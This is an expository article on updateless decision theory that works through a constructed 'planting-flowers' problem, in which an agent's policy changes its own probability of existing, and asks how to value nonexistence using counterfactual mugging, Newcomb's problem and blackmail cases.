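# The planting-flowers problem in updateless decision theory

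## How updateless decision theory chooses a policy

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain of the outcome. Updateless decision theory (UDT), one of its newer proposals, goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong. An agent that follows UDT picks the overall plan that looks best from a standpoint before it has observed anything, and keeps to that plan even when an observation seems to make part of it pointless. The planting-flowers problem is a thought experiment about an awkward case for UDT, in which an agent's plan affects how likely that agent is to exist.

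*Utility* is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A bet that wins 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise loses 2 has an expected utility of 3 − 1.4 = 1.6. In the examples below, one dollar counts as one unit of utility. An *observation* is something the agent learns during the problem, such as how a coin landed, and an *action* is what it does in response. The *prior* is the set of probabilities the agent assigns before making any of the observations in the problem.

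A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation it might face. "Take an umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it at home" is a policy. So is "take it whatever the forecast". With two possible forecasts and two possible actions, there are four policies, and the number grows quickly as situations and actions are added.

The updateless rule is then short. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, and do what that policy prescribes for the situation you are in. In symbols, if *h* runs over the complete ways things could go and π is a policy, the agent picks the π that maximises

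$$EU(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, U(h).$$

In most accounts of rational choice, the agent instead *updates* on what it observes. It discards the possibilities that the observation rules out and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. It then picks the best action according to the new probabilities.

### Counterfactual mugging

The usual example of the two procedures choosing differently is counterfactual mugging, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being who never lies and can predict what anyone would do in a given situation, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid the 100 dollars on tails. The agent first learns of this when Omega announces that the coin landed tails.

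Omega is a *predictor*, meaning something in the story that responds to the agent's policy, with a stated accuracy, before the agent acts. Here the accuracy is perfect. The agent makes only one decision, so there are two policies to compare.

| Policy | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
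| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So a UDT agent hands over the money. This looks absurd once the coin has landed, because the agent can no longer win the 10,000 dollars and paying only makes it 100 dollars poorer. An agent that updates gives heads a probability of zero, compares −100 with 0, and refuses. Nesov stated this objection as bluntly as any critic. He also ruled out signing a contract beforehand that makes refusing expensive, since the agent learns of the game too late. Under UDT, an agent should honour a plan that it would have made but never did make, though philosophers dispute this.

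Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. If Omega guesses correctly with probability α, the paying policy is worth −50 + 5,000α and the refusing policy is worth 5,000(1 − α), so paying is better when α exceeds 0.505. At 75% accuracy, paying is worth 3,700 and refusing is worth 1,250.

UDT needs the right prior. In the discussion under Nesov's post, one commenter invented "No-mega", who gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent's prior assigns probability *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* to meeting Omega. Paying Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − *p*) dollars and refusing is worth 10,000*p*, so paying is better only while *p* is below about 0.33. An agent that considers the two equally likely should refuse. UDT turns a prior into a policy but doesn't help find the prior, which must cover everything that might happen from the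 start. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the theory only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all the possible situations.

*Embedded Agency* describes an equivalent but less far-fetched problem than the one with Omega, in the form of a card game. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and she may show it. When the card is low, she gains by showing it. But if she always shows her low cards, anyone who knows her habits can infer that a card she hides is high. To keep her high cards secret, she has to hide her low cards too. When she draws a low card, she therefore gives up a gain for the sake of a benefit she would have received only if the card had been high.

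### Acts, and mappings from observations to acts

UDT is usually contrasted with two older theories, causal and evidential decision theory, which both evaluate single acts given what the agent now knows. Evidential decision theory asks how good the world probably is, given that the agent performs the act. Causal decision theory counts only what the act brings about. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the causal value of an act *A* as the sum of P(K)u(A, K), where each *K* is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. The weights P(K) are the same for every act, whereas an evidential theorist uses P(K | A). The standard test is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque one holds a million if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take the opaque box alone,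 and nothing otherwise. The evidential agent takes only the opaque box, because people who do so find a million in it. The causal agent takes both, because the contents are already fixed. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate that if the predictor is right only 75% of the time, the expected value judged in advance is 750,000 dollars for one-boxing and 251,000 for two-boxing.

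UDT and evidential decision theory agree in Newcomb's problem but not in counterfactual mugging. Once an agent knows that the coin came up tails, paying neither causes it to receive the 10,000 nor is evidence that it will, so agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay.

Dai described the agent as a program that receives a string of memories and sensory data and returns an output. For each possible output, the program estimates how everything it cares about would go, and it picks the output with the best expected result. It never explicitly updates on its input, so possibilities in which it would have received a different input keep their original weights in the calculation. If the choice makes no difference to those possibilities, they cancel out. Predictors need no special treatment, because if a predictor's guess varies with the program's output, the estimate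 for each output includes the guess that would go with it.

The name "updateless decision theory" came later, and so did the formula given above. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, a chronology that Issa Rice began, Dai published the first post on 13 August 2009 and a repair to it on 18 February 2010. In the original version, now called UDT1, the agent chooses an act for the input it has received. In the repaired version, UDT1.1, the agent chooses a whole mapping from inputs to outputs and then looks up its own input in it. McAllister's *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* compares the two in symbols. In UDT1 the probabilities of outcomes depend on one input and one output, and the agent has to repeat the calculation for each input it receives, whereas in UDT1.1 they depend on the complete mapping, and the agent can do the whole calculation before any input arrives.

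A constructed example shows why an agent would compare whole mappings from observations to actions instead of choosing each action separately. A fair coin decides whether the agent sees a red light or a green one, and the agent must answer A or B. A predictor pays it 10 if its answers to the two lights would differ, and nothing if they would match. Two of the four possible mappings give different answers, so an agent that compares mappings picks one of those and gets 10. An agent that considers one light at a time has no reason to prefer A to B under red unless it already knows what it would do under green. If it breaks ties alphabetically, it will answer A to either light and get nothing. This problem can't arise in counterfactual mugging, because the agent has a choice to make under only one observation.

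Others had recommended choosing policies over acts before Dai did. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) trace the idea to Gauthier in 1994 and to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in 2004, and mention a similar proposal by Meacham from 2010. To compare policies, the agent has to know what the world would be like if its decision procedure gave a different output than it really does, and Soares and Fallenstein knew of no fully satisfactory way to formalise that. Thought experiments like counterfactual mugging avoid this difficulty by stipulating how well the predictor tracks the policy.

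### When updating makes no difference

Most of the time none of this matters. Suppose nothing in the world responds to the agent's policy. Each observation *o* then has a fixed probability P(o), and how well things go after *o* depends only on what the agent does after *o*. The expected utility of a policy falls apart into separate pieces, one per observation:

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_o P(o)\; E[\,u(\pi(o)) \mid o\,].$$

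The agent can maximise the total by maximising each piece, and the action that maximises the piece for *o* is exactly the action an updating agent would choose after seeing *o*. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses this decomposition to prove the result by contradiction. If the best policy in advance prescribed inferior actions after a set of observations with positive total probability, replacing only those actions with better ones would give a higher total, so the policy would not have been the best in advance.

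Dai made the same point with an urn of five red and five white balls. An agent draws the balls one at a time. Before each draw, it states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it receives a score that rewards accuracy. The agent chooses, without updating, the mapping from past draws to predictions that has the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. Under that mapping, it always states the share of red among the remaining balls (0.5 at first, 4/9 after one red, 3/8 after two reds), which is the same probability that an agent that updates would state.

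In counterfactual mugging, the agent can't maximise the sum one term at a time, because what it receives on heads depends on what its policy prescribes for *tails*. The predictor creates this dependence, which disappears if its predictions are no better than chance. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes a version of Newcomb's problem that illustrates this. The agent takes one box with probability *p*, and a predictor of accuracy α predicts one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). At α = 0.5, this probability is 0.5 for every *p*, so the policy can't affect the prediction and the agent may as well take both boxes.

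How accurate the predictor must be for one-boxing to be optimal depends on the prizes. By the calculation in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), an evidential agent takes one box whenever the predictor does better than chance and the large prize is large enough relative to the small one. With prizes of a million and a thousand, an accuracy of just over 50.05% is enough. With the rewards in the infra-Bayesian experiment, two-boxing stays optimal up to an accuracy of about 55%.

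### When the chance of being asked depends on the answer

Omega's coin is fair whatever the agent's policy is. The policy affects how much the agent gets on heads, but agents who pay and agents who refuse face the request equally often. A predictor can also make the chance of facing a situation depend on the agent's policy.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case in which the effect is very large. An agent that trades on the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then writes to the agent to explain the procedure and ask for 100 million dollars, but only if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse.

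An agent that would pay gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million. An agent that would refuse gets the letter only 0.4% of the time and has an expected loss of 0.6 million. An evidential agent that has received the letter still pays, because it expects to lose 100 million if it pays, since there is then no scandal, and 150 million if it refuses, since there is then one. It now assigns probability one to the letter's arrival, so its calculation leaves out the main cost of being a payer, which is that such letters keep coming.

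A causal agent refuses here, since paying can't undo a scandal. It does badly in a companion case, where the researcher has a computer virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher releases the virus only when confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so a causal agent would pay, and the researcher therefore releases it. An agent with a policy of refusing would lose at least $150 million if the virus were released, but the researcher never releases it because the agent wouldn't pay.

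The chance of receiving the letter, or the virus, is a *policy-dependent probability*, meaning that it depends on the agent's policy. This is why the formula for UDT contains P(h | π) rather than P(h). In the planting-flowers problem, the policy affects the probability that the agent who is supposed to carry it out exists.

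## What the planting-flowers problem asks

The original statement of the planting-flowers problem is hard to trace, so the version below is reconstructed from the three features that identify it: a choice about planting flowers, a chance of nonexistence that depends on the agent's policy, and a *backup utility*, a value for the outcome in which the agent doesn't exist. The numbers are also invented, and the resulting example is called "the worked case" from here on.

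A predictor is deciding whether to create an agent. It studies the agent's design and forecasts whether the agent, if created, would plant flowers in an empty flower bed. The predictor is more likely to create the agent if it forecasts planting. Once created, the agent learns how it came to exist and either plants flowers or leaves the bed empty. The predictor takes no further part and doesn't punish the agent if the forecast was wrong.

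### The choice with existence fixed

Suppose first that there is no predictor and the agent exists whatever it does. It does better by leaving the flower bed empty, which gets it 10, than by planting flowers, which gets it 9. The 10 covers everything good in the agent's life, and the trouble of digging reduces it by 1.

Causal, evidential and updateless decision theory (UDT) agree on this. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes causal theory as differing from evidential theory in holding fixed whatever the agent can't control. Here nothing outside the agent's control varies with the act, so holding such things fixed makes no difference. For UDT, the agent is certain to exist under both policies, so their expected utilities are 10 and 9. Therefore, if a theory recommends planting in the full problem, the predictor must be the reason.

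Other thought experiments of this type are harder to interpret because people have several reasons for wanting to pay or refuse. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* describes Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which Omega finds someone stranded in the desert, who will die without a lift, and offers one only if it predicts that the person will pay 10,000 dollars on reaching civilisation. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing more by paying, just as the agent at the flower bed gains nothing more by planting. But many people would say that the traveller should pay out of gratitude, or because a deal is a deal, and those reasons have nothing to do with policies. In the blackmail cases, dislike of the blackmailer is a reason to refuse. Planting flowers doesn't repay a debt, keep a promise or give in to a threat, so these reasons don't apply to it.

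Planting lowers the value of an agent's life only slightly, from 10 to 9, so that the answer depends little on how poor a life can get before nonexistence is preferable. If planting took away 9 of the 10, a planter's life would be barely worth having, and that question would matter. The reduction can't be zero, because an agent that was certain to exist would then be indifferent and might plant for no reason.

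A drawback of the example is that people like flowers, so a reader's intuition that the agent should plant may come from feeling that flowers are worth a little digging anyway. The 1 has to be the net loss from planting, after subtracting any pleasure the agent gets from the flowers.

### Who predicts, and how accurately

*SUDT*, a post that sets out a simplified updateless theory because UDT itself is "somewhat underspecified", lists what a decision problem needs before the theory can solve it: a set of possible worlds with a prior over them, the situations in which the agent has to decide, the actions available in each, and functions that give the outcomes and their utilities. The story above supplies one situation and two actions, and the rest depends on details that a casual telling would skip.

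Suppose the predictor creates the agent exactly when it forecasts planting, and its forecasts are right with probability α for planters and non-planters alike. A planter then exists with probability α and a non-planter with probability 1 − α. At α = 0.5 the policy has no effect on the chance of existing, so the agent should leave the bed empty. At α = 1 non-planters never exist. *The Story So Far* assumes that Omega makes more than 1,000 correct predictions for each mistake, which would give a non-planter less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing.

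The worked case is milder, giving planters a 0.9 chance of existing and non-planters a 0.5 chance. These add up to more than one, so the predictor must sometimes create agents it expects to leave the bed empty. For example, it might create every agent it expects to plant and 40% of the others. If it is right five times in six, a planter exists with probability 5/6 + (1/6 × 0.4) = 0.9 and a non-planter with probability 1/6 + (5/6 × 0.4) = 0.5. No rule could produce both figures if the predictor were better than chance but right less than five times in six.

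The problem also requires something that responds to the agent's policy, because a correlation between planting and existing isn't enough. Without a predictor, keen gardeners might still have more children and pass on their taste for gardening. Planters would then be overrepresented among the people who exist, but whether this particular agent's parents had it would not depend on whether it plants.

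That version resembles the Smoking Lesion problem, in which a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. *Coherent Care*, an essay on what counts as a decision problem, argues that nobody can consistently put a causal agent into it. An agent that knows it follows causal decision theory knows that it will smoke whether or not it has the lesion. It must conclude either that the statistics are wrong or that they don't apply to it. A causal agent in the gardening family is in the same position, since it knows that it won't plant.

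### What nonexistence means

"Nonexistence" could mean that the predictor never created the agent, or that the agent exists but never reaches the flower bed. Parfit's Hitchhiker is closer to the second case, because the traveller who dies in the desert was alive beforehand and had time to become the kind of person who pays.

A standard argument for updateless choice relies on an earlier self. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the early versions of an agent that updates would predictably regret what the later versions decide, and would constrain those decisions in advance if they could. But an agent that the predictor never created has no early version, and even an agent that does exist had no chance to commit before the predictor made its forecast.

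Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, treats this as a special case. He thinks that any reasonable agent will early on turn itself into one that pays in counterfactual mugging, but an agent can't do that before it exists. In his example, Omega tells someone that there was a 50-50 chance of a person with radically different values being born instead. If the two possible people could have negotiated beforehand, each might have agreed to do something for the other's values. But whichever one is able to negotiate has already been born and has nothing to gain from the deal. Armstrong compares the deal to insurance against never existing, which a person could only take out after they exist.

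His example differs somewhat from the planting-flowers problem. In his example, the odds of being born are fixed at 50-50, and the person who keeps the deal serves someone else's values. A planter's policy raises its own chance of existing, and the planter gives something up in the same branch in which it benefits. But the point about timing still applies. If nonexistence means never having been created, the question is whether an agent should stick to a commitment that no version of it was ever in a position to make.

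The backup utility is also a different sort of quantity under each meaning. *Essential Miscellanea* describes an update rule from infra-Bayesianism, a framework in which an agent plans for the worst case among a set of environments. An agent using this rule keeps track of the probability of reaching its current situation and the expected utility that comes from the possibilities in which it doesn't. To calculate that expected utility, the agent has to know what its policy does in those possibilities. If the agent merely misses the flower bed and spends the day fishing, its utility depends on how well it fishes, so the problem would have to describe that day. If the agent never exists, it does nothing, and whoever sets the problem has to supply a number for the utility.

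It can also be unclear which agent is missing. *Your existence is informative*, a post about what people can infer from being alive, runs into this problem when defining "this planet" across several possible worlds. The definition has to pick out a planet even in a world where you don't exist, and the post chooses one at random. With the flower bed, suppose the predictor rejects one design and builds a near-duplicate that differs only in its attitude to gardening. You could say that the first agent doesn't exist, or that it exists with a different policy. The worked case avoids this ambiguity because the predictor either creates the agent or creates nobody.

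### What the agent knows when it chooses

*Coherent Care* distinguishes a *decision-point* from a *decision problem*. A decision-point consists of the agent's beliefs, preferences and available actions at some moment. A decision problem maps the agent's whole way of making decisions to a world, possibly with some chance involved.

"You exist, there is an empty flower bed in front of you, and planting costs 1" describes a decision-point. Read that way, the problem is the same as the choice with existence fixed, and the agent should keep its 10. The full story is a decision problem, because agents that decide differently also exist at different rates. Much of the disagreement about the answer is over whether that difference should still matter to an agent that is certain it exists.

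However, the agent might not be certain, depending on how the predictor makes its forecast. Suppose the predictor runs a simulation so detailed that the simulated agent has experiences. The simulated agent will also seem to see an empty flower bed, and it can't tell that it isn't the real agent. Armstrong allows an exception to his argument here, since an agent that may be the simulation could profit from agreeing to the deal.

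If the agent might be the simulation, planting might cause the predictor to create the real agent. A causal decision theorist could then recommend planting without appealing to policies, provided the simulated agent cares whether its real counterpart exists. The problem would then no longer distinguish UDT from causal decision theory.

*Coherent Care* discusses a strict requirement that Omega imagine only agents that know they might be imaginary, which would make this uncertainty unavoidable. The essay leans towards a looser requirement, which lets a predictor ask what an agent would do if it saw something that may never happen. The worked case needs the looser requirement because its predictor reads the agent's design without running it, so any agent that finds itself at the flower bed can be sure it is real.

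### Whose welfare the utility counts

So far, the 10 and the 9 have stood for what the agent itself gets, but they could also include what other people get. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) works through problems such as Sleeping Beauty, in which agents are unsure who or when they are, and finds that agents reach different decisions depending on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards each other.

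This could spoil the flower case. Suppose the neighbours would get 3 units of enjoyment from the flowers, and the agent counts their enjoyment equally with its own. Planting is then worth 12 and not planting 10, so the agent plants even if it is certain to exist, and the predictor makes no difference to the answer.

Caring about other people also makes it easier to value nonexistence. The neighbours still exist in the world without the agent, so an altruistic agent can value that world by how well they do in it. A purely selfish agent has no similar basis for valuing that world, because it isn't there to do well or badly, and it isn't obvious that the value should be zero.

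In the *Lucky Omega Problem*, a program makes the choices in a game set up by Omega, but the Programmer who submitted it receives the utility. If the agent at the flower bed were such a program, the Programmer could value its nonexistence like any other event. The Programmer would exist either way and could submit whichever program had the better expected result, so most of the puzzle would disappear. In the worked case, the agent that chooses is also the one that benefits, and the flowers do nothing for anyone else.

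The full problem also needs a backup utility, the value of not existing, on the same scale as the 10 and the 9. If the agent's existence were fixed, only the difference between the two payoffs would matter, and payoffs of 110 and 109 would pose the same choice. If the agent might not exist, however, adding 100 to the value of both lives but not to the value of nonexistence gives it far more to lose by not existing, and could change which policy is best.

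## Adding a chance of nonexistence and a backup utility

Once the predictor is reintroduced, the agent's policy affects both how likely it is to exist and how good its life is if it does. In the worked case, the *nonexistence probability*, q, is 0.1 for an agent whose policy is to plant and 0.5 for one whose policy is to leave the bed empty. Both are prior probabilities, so a UDT agent keeps using them even when it is standing at the flower bed and knows that it exists.

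### A sum with a missing term

Each policy has two outcomes, because the agent either exists or doesn't, and so far only existing has a utility. The sums for the two expected utilities are therefore incomplete:

$$\text{plant: } 0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times \,? = 8.1 + 0.1 \times \,?$$

$$\text{leave empty: } 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times \,? = 5 + 0.5 \times \,?$$

The known parts favour planting by 3.1. But the unknown value of nonexistence has a weight of 0.5 for a non-planter and only 0.1 for a planter, so a high value helps non-planters more. If nonexistence were as good as the best available life, a non-planter would be certain to get 10, while a planter could expect only 9.1.

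Leaving out the terms that have no assigned utility gives the same totals as setting the utility of nonexistence to zero. This makes nonexistence 10 units worse than a life with an empty flower bed and 1 unit better than a life worth −1. An agent might rank nonexistence there, but nothing in the description of the predictor or the flower bed implies that it must.

### The condition for planting

The backup utility, b, completes the sums. If a policy has a nonexistence probability of q and gives the agent a utility of u when it exists, its value is

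$$V = (1 - q)\,u + q\,b.$$

Here are the results for several values of b, with the same b for both policies.

| Backup utility b | Value of planting | Value of leaving the bed empty | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 7.1 | 0 | Plant |
| 0 | 8.1 | 5 | Plant |
| 5 | 8.6 | 7.5 | Plant |
| 7.75 | 8.875 | 8.875 | Equal |
| 8 | 8.9 | 9 | Leave empty |
| 10 | 9.1 | 10 | Leave empty |

The general condition comes from subtracting one value from the other. Let u now be the utility of a life without planting and c the cost of planting, so that a planter's life is worth u − c. Let q<sub>P</sub> be the nonexistence probability for planters and q<sub>N</sub> the one for non-planters. Then

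$$V_P - V_N = (q_N - q_P)(u - b) - (1 - q_P)\,c.$$

Planting is better when this is positive. Planting raises the agent's chance of existing by q<sub>N</sub> − q<sub>P</sub>, which is worth more the further the utility of nonexistence falls below that of an ordinary life. But a planter loses c utility whenever it exists, which happens with probability 1 − q<sub>P</sub>. In the worked case the condition is 0.4 × (10 − b) > 0.9, so the agent should plant if b is below 7.75.

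A planter's life is worth 9, so one might have expected the agent to plant whenever b is below 9. At b = 8, existing as a planter is still better than not existing, and yet planting is the worse policy. Imagine 100 agents that could each have either policy. As planters, 90 of them would exist, and as non-planters 50 would. Match the cases up so that 50 agents exist under either policy, 40 exist only if they are planters, and 10 never exist. Planting costs each of the 50 one unit, for a total of 50. It brings each of the 40 a life worth 9 in place of nonexistence, for a total gain of 40 × (9 − b). At b = 8 that gain is only 40, so the agents who would have existed anyway lose more than the others gain. (Other ways of matching up the cases give the same overall result, because the expected utility of each policy depends only on its own probabilities.)

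With a perfect predictor, nobody who exists under one policy would exist under the other, and the threshold would rise to 9. A predictor that hardly responds to the policy lowers the threshold. If non-planters had a 0.15 probability of not existing instead of 0.5, the agent should plant only if b were below −8, so it would have to consider nonexistence much worse than a life barely worth having.

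For the simpler predictor described earlier, which creates only the agents it expects to plant and has an accuracy of α, planting is the better policy when (2α − 1)(10 − b) > α. This requires an accuracy of about 53% if b = 0 and more than two-thirds if b = 8. The required accuracy therefore depends partly on how the agent ranks nonexistence, whereas in counterfactual mugging it depended only on the amounts of money.

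The same goes for how much utility the agent should give up to plant the flowers. At b = 0, planting remains the better policy until the agent has to give up about 4.4, nearly half of what makes its life good. At b = 8, the limit is 0.89, so the loss of 1 used in the table is just enough to make not planting better.

### When the backup utility cancels

If both policies have the same probability of nonexistence and the same b, then b doesn't affect which policy is better. For example, if q is also 0.5 for planters, planting has value 4.5 + 0.5b and leaving the bed empty has value 5 + 0.5b, so leaving it empty is better by 0.5 for any b.

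This is why people can make ordinary decisions without putting a value on never having been born. A person's prior, if it goes back far enough, includes many possibilities in which their parents never met. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can ignore all of these possibilities, because taking it doesn't change how likely they were.

The cancellation also explains why other problems with predictors don't require this number. In a high-stakes variant of counterfactual mugging in *SUDT*, Omega tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads and, if it does, asks the agent to choose between "H" and "T". Omega then creates a benevolent AI if the agent chooses H and destroys the world if it chooses T. If the coin lands tails, Omega predicts what the agent would have chosen on heads, then creates the benevolent AI if the prediction is T and destroys the world if it is H. The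 updateless policy is to choose T, which gives a 99.9% chance of the benevolent AI, even though an agent that has just learned the coin landed heads knows that choosing T will destroy the world.

In the discussion under the post, one commenter proposed an agent that doesn't care about worlds it isn't in. This agent assigns the same utility to good and bad outcomes in the tails world, so it chooses H. The value of that shared utility doesn't affect the choice, because tails has a probability of 0.999 under every policy. In the flower problem, an agent with the same attitude would still need to assign a specific utility to nonexistence, because planting moves 0.4 of the probability from nonexistence to existence.

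### When the backup utility depends on the policy

The backup utility doesn't have to be the same for both policies. If it is b<sub>P</sub> for planters and b<sub>N</sub> for non-planters, the agent should plant when

$$8.1 + 0.1\,b_P > 5 + 0.5\,b_N.$$

A change in b<sub>N</sub> matters five times as much as an equal change in b<sub>P</sub>, because non-planters are five times as likely not to exist. If b<sub>P</sub> is zero, the agent should leave the bed empty when b<sub>N</sub> is above 6.2. If b<sub>N</sub> is zero, it should leave the bed empty only when b<sub>P</sub> is below −31.

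If we can freely choose a separate backup utility for each policy, we can get either answer, so something in the story must make the agent's absence better under one policy than under the other. Such a difference is harder to find than it looks. Suppose the predictor creates every agent it expects to plant and 40% of the rest. An agent then fails to exist only if the predictor expected it not to plant. If the agent is really a planter, the prediction was wrong, but the predictor doesn't know that and will do the same thing next in either case, whether that is leaving the plot as it is, selling it, or planting the flowers itself. The world without the agent is the same under both policies, so it is appropriate to use the same b for both.

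The two backup utilities can differ only if something other than that forecast responds to the policy, such as a replacement agent. Suppose that whenever the predictor creates nobody, a neighbour builds a substitute with the same policy as the missing agent and gives it its own flower bed. The substitute gets 9 if the policy is to plant and 10 if it isn't. If the agent values the substitute's life exactly as much as its own, then b<sub>P</sub> is 9 and b<sub>N</sub> is 10, so planting is worth 9 overall and leaving the bed empty is worth 10, the same as in the choice with existence fixed. The predictor no longer gives the agent any reason to plant, because the agent doesn't mind whether it or the substitute lives.

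An agent that values the substitute's life at half its own has backup utilities of 4.5 and 5. Planting is then worth 8.55 and leaving the bed empty is worth 7.5, so the agent should plant. Leaving the bed empty becomes the better policy once the agent values the substitute's life at more than about 76% of its own.

### Fixing the scale

The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. If we add 100 to every utility in the worked case, including b, the value of each policy rises by 100, because the probabilities of existing and not existing add up to one. With b originally at zero, planting is now worth 108.1 and leaving the bed empty is worth 105, so the difference is still 3.1. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't affect the choice either.

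Adding a constant to the utilities of existing without changing b can change which action is best. With b = 8, the agent should leave the bed empty, but if 100 is added to the utility of both lives, planting is worth 98.9 and leaving the bed empty is worth 59, so the agent should plant. With b = 0, the agent should plant, but if 10 is subtracted from both lives, their utilities become −1 and 0. Planting is then worth −0.9 and leaving the bed empty is worth 0, so the agent should no longer plant.

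Each of these changes describes an agent with different preferences. In a problem where existence is fixed, the zero point of the payoffs is arbitrary. It is therefore a mistake to reuse those payoffs and assign zero to nonexistence as though the two zeros meant the same thing.

We can avoid the issue by stating the condition without referring to a zero point. In the worked case, the agent should plant if an ordinary life is better than nonexistence by more than 2.25 times the utility the agent loses by planting. Both quantities are differences in utility, so adding a constant to the whole scale doesn't change them.

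It is even possible to state the condition without a number for b. Under either policy, the agent has at least a 0.1 chance of not existing, and that part cancels. What remains is a 0.9 chance of a planter's life, compared with a 0.5 chance of a non-planter's life and a 0.4 chance of nonexistence. Dividing everything by 0.9 turns this into a choice between

- a planter's life for certain, and
- a lottery with a 5/9 chance of a non-planter's life and a 4/9 chance of never existing.

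The agent should plant if it prefers the certain life to the lottery. If b = 0, the lottery is worth about 5.6, well below the certain life's 9. If b = 8, the lottery is worth about 9.1, so the agent should accept the risk and leave the bed empty. An agent that knows which of these two prospects it prefers can choose a policy, even if it has never thought of nonexistence as having a utility.

### What the backup utility could represent

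Perhaps b reflects the agent's concern for the world without it. Suppose the agent has a friend whose life is worth 20 whether or not the agent exists, and the agent values the friend's welfare as much as its own. The two lives available to the agent are now worth 30 and 29 instead of 10 and 9. But b also includes the friend's 20, so the friend's welfare raises every outcome by the same amount. It therefore doesn't affect the choice or help the agent determine how much its own absence matters.

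If an altruistic agent adds up everyone's welfare, it contributes nothing to the total when it doesn't exist, so b is 20. That is 10 less than the total when the agent exists and leaves the bed empty, so it should plant, just as a selfish agent with b = 0 should. If the friend would be 8 units better off without the agent, b rises to 28 and the agent should leave the bed empty. Now suppose the agent cares about *average* welfare and the friend's welfare is 20 in every case. The average is 15 if the agent exists and doesn't plant, 14.5 if it plants, and 20 if it never exists. This agent would prefer not to exist, so it wouldn't plant flowers to make its existence more likely. An altruist's backup utility therefore depends on how it thinks different people's welfare should be combined, which is an ethical question outside decision theory.

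Alternatively, b could stand for the results of a replacement, as in the example of the substitute. This gives b a definite value only if the agent has a view about how much another agent's life counts compared with its own. In the discussion under *SUDT*, a commenter raised a problem with combining UDT and selfishness. Two copies of a UDT agent care equally about the first copy, because both still follow the original's utility function, whereas each copy of a selfish human cares more about itself. If the agent values copies as a UDT agent does, a close enough copy would be nearly as good as the agent, and b could be close to the value of its own life, but if it is selfish like the human, the copy might count for very little. The commenter thought it unclear whether agents ought to be selfish in this way, and until that is settled, the existence of a replacement doesn't determine b.

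The person who sets the problem can also stipulate a value for b. This is less arbitrary than it sounds, because the 10 and the 9 are stipulated too. A reply in the same discussion argued that an agent's values are part of the definition of the problem, and that a decision theory shouldn't restrict them. Even somebody who prefers the destruction of the world can use an updateless theory to work out how best to achieve it. On this view, UDT gives a complete answer to the flower problem for each value of b. The commenter who had proposed the indifferent agent wanted more from the theory, perhaps a rule against utilities that favour the decider's own world. Such a rule would limit the possible values of b, but it would also make UDT partly a moral theory.

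In *Coherent Care*, a decision problem yields a utility as well as a world, which fits well with stipulating a backup utility. The definition covers runs in which the world turns out to contain no agent, and those need a utility too. But the problem assigns this utility, and the agent may not agree with it. Suppose the problem scores nonexistence at 0 while the agent values it at 8. Given its own preferences, the agent does best to leave the bed empty, and it gets an expected score of 5 when it could have had 8.1. *Coherent Care* argues that it is unfair to give an agent a false description of its problem and then penalize it for the wrong answer. That argument is about the agent's beliefs, but it also applies to a score for nonexistence that the agent doesn't know about or doesn't share. A stipulated b should therefore be a claim about what this agent prefers.

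### Whether nonexistence can have a value

Some people will object that no value of b could be right, because something can be good or bad for a person only if that person exists. When the predictor creates nobody, no one misses out on the garden or escapes the digging, so it makes no sense to say that nonexistence is worse for the agent than a life worth 10, better, or equally good.

This objection applies to b = 0 as much as to b = 8. Assigning zero ranks nonexistence below a life worth 10 and above a life worth −1, even if it is meant only to express that nothing of value happens to an absent agent. According to the objection, no such ranking is possible. If the objection is correct, neither policy has an expected utility, and UDT can't recommend either. Comparing only the outcomes in which the agent exists would favour leaving the bed empty by 10 to 9, but it would exclude the possibilities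 in which the agent doesn't exist, which UDT was supposed to keep.

The usual reply is that a utility function represents preferences over outcomes, and a preference doesn't have to concern the welfare of the one who has it. People write wills and buy life insurance because they care what happens after they die. Never having existed is different from having died, but people have preferences about that too. Someone who is glad to have been born prefers the actual world to one without them. The agent doing the ranking exists, so it can prefer one outcome to another even if it is missing from one of them. So b = 8 means that this agent, comparing whole outcomes, ranks its own nonexistence a little below a life spent planting flowers, not that a nonexistent agent enjoys a fairly pleasant condition.

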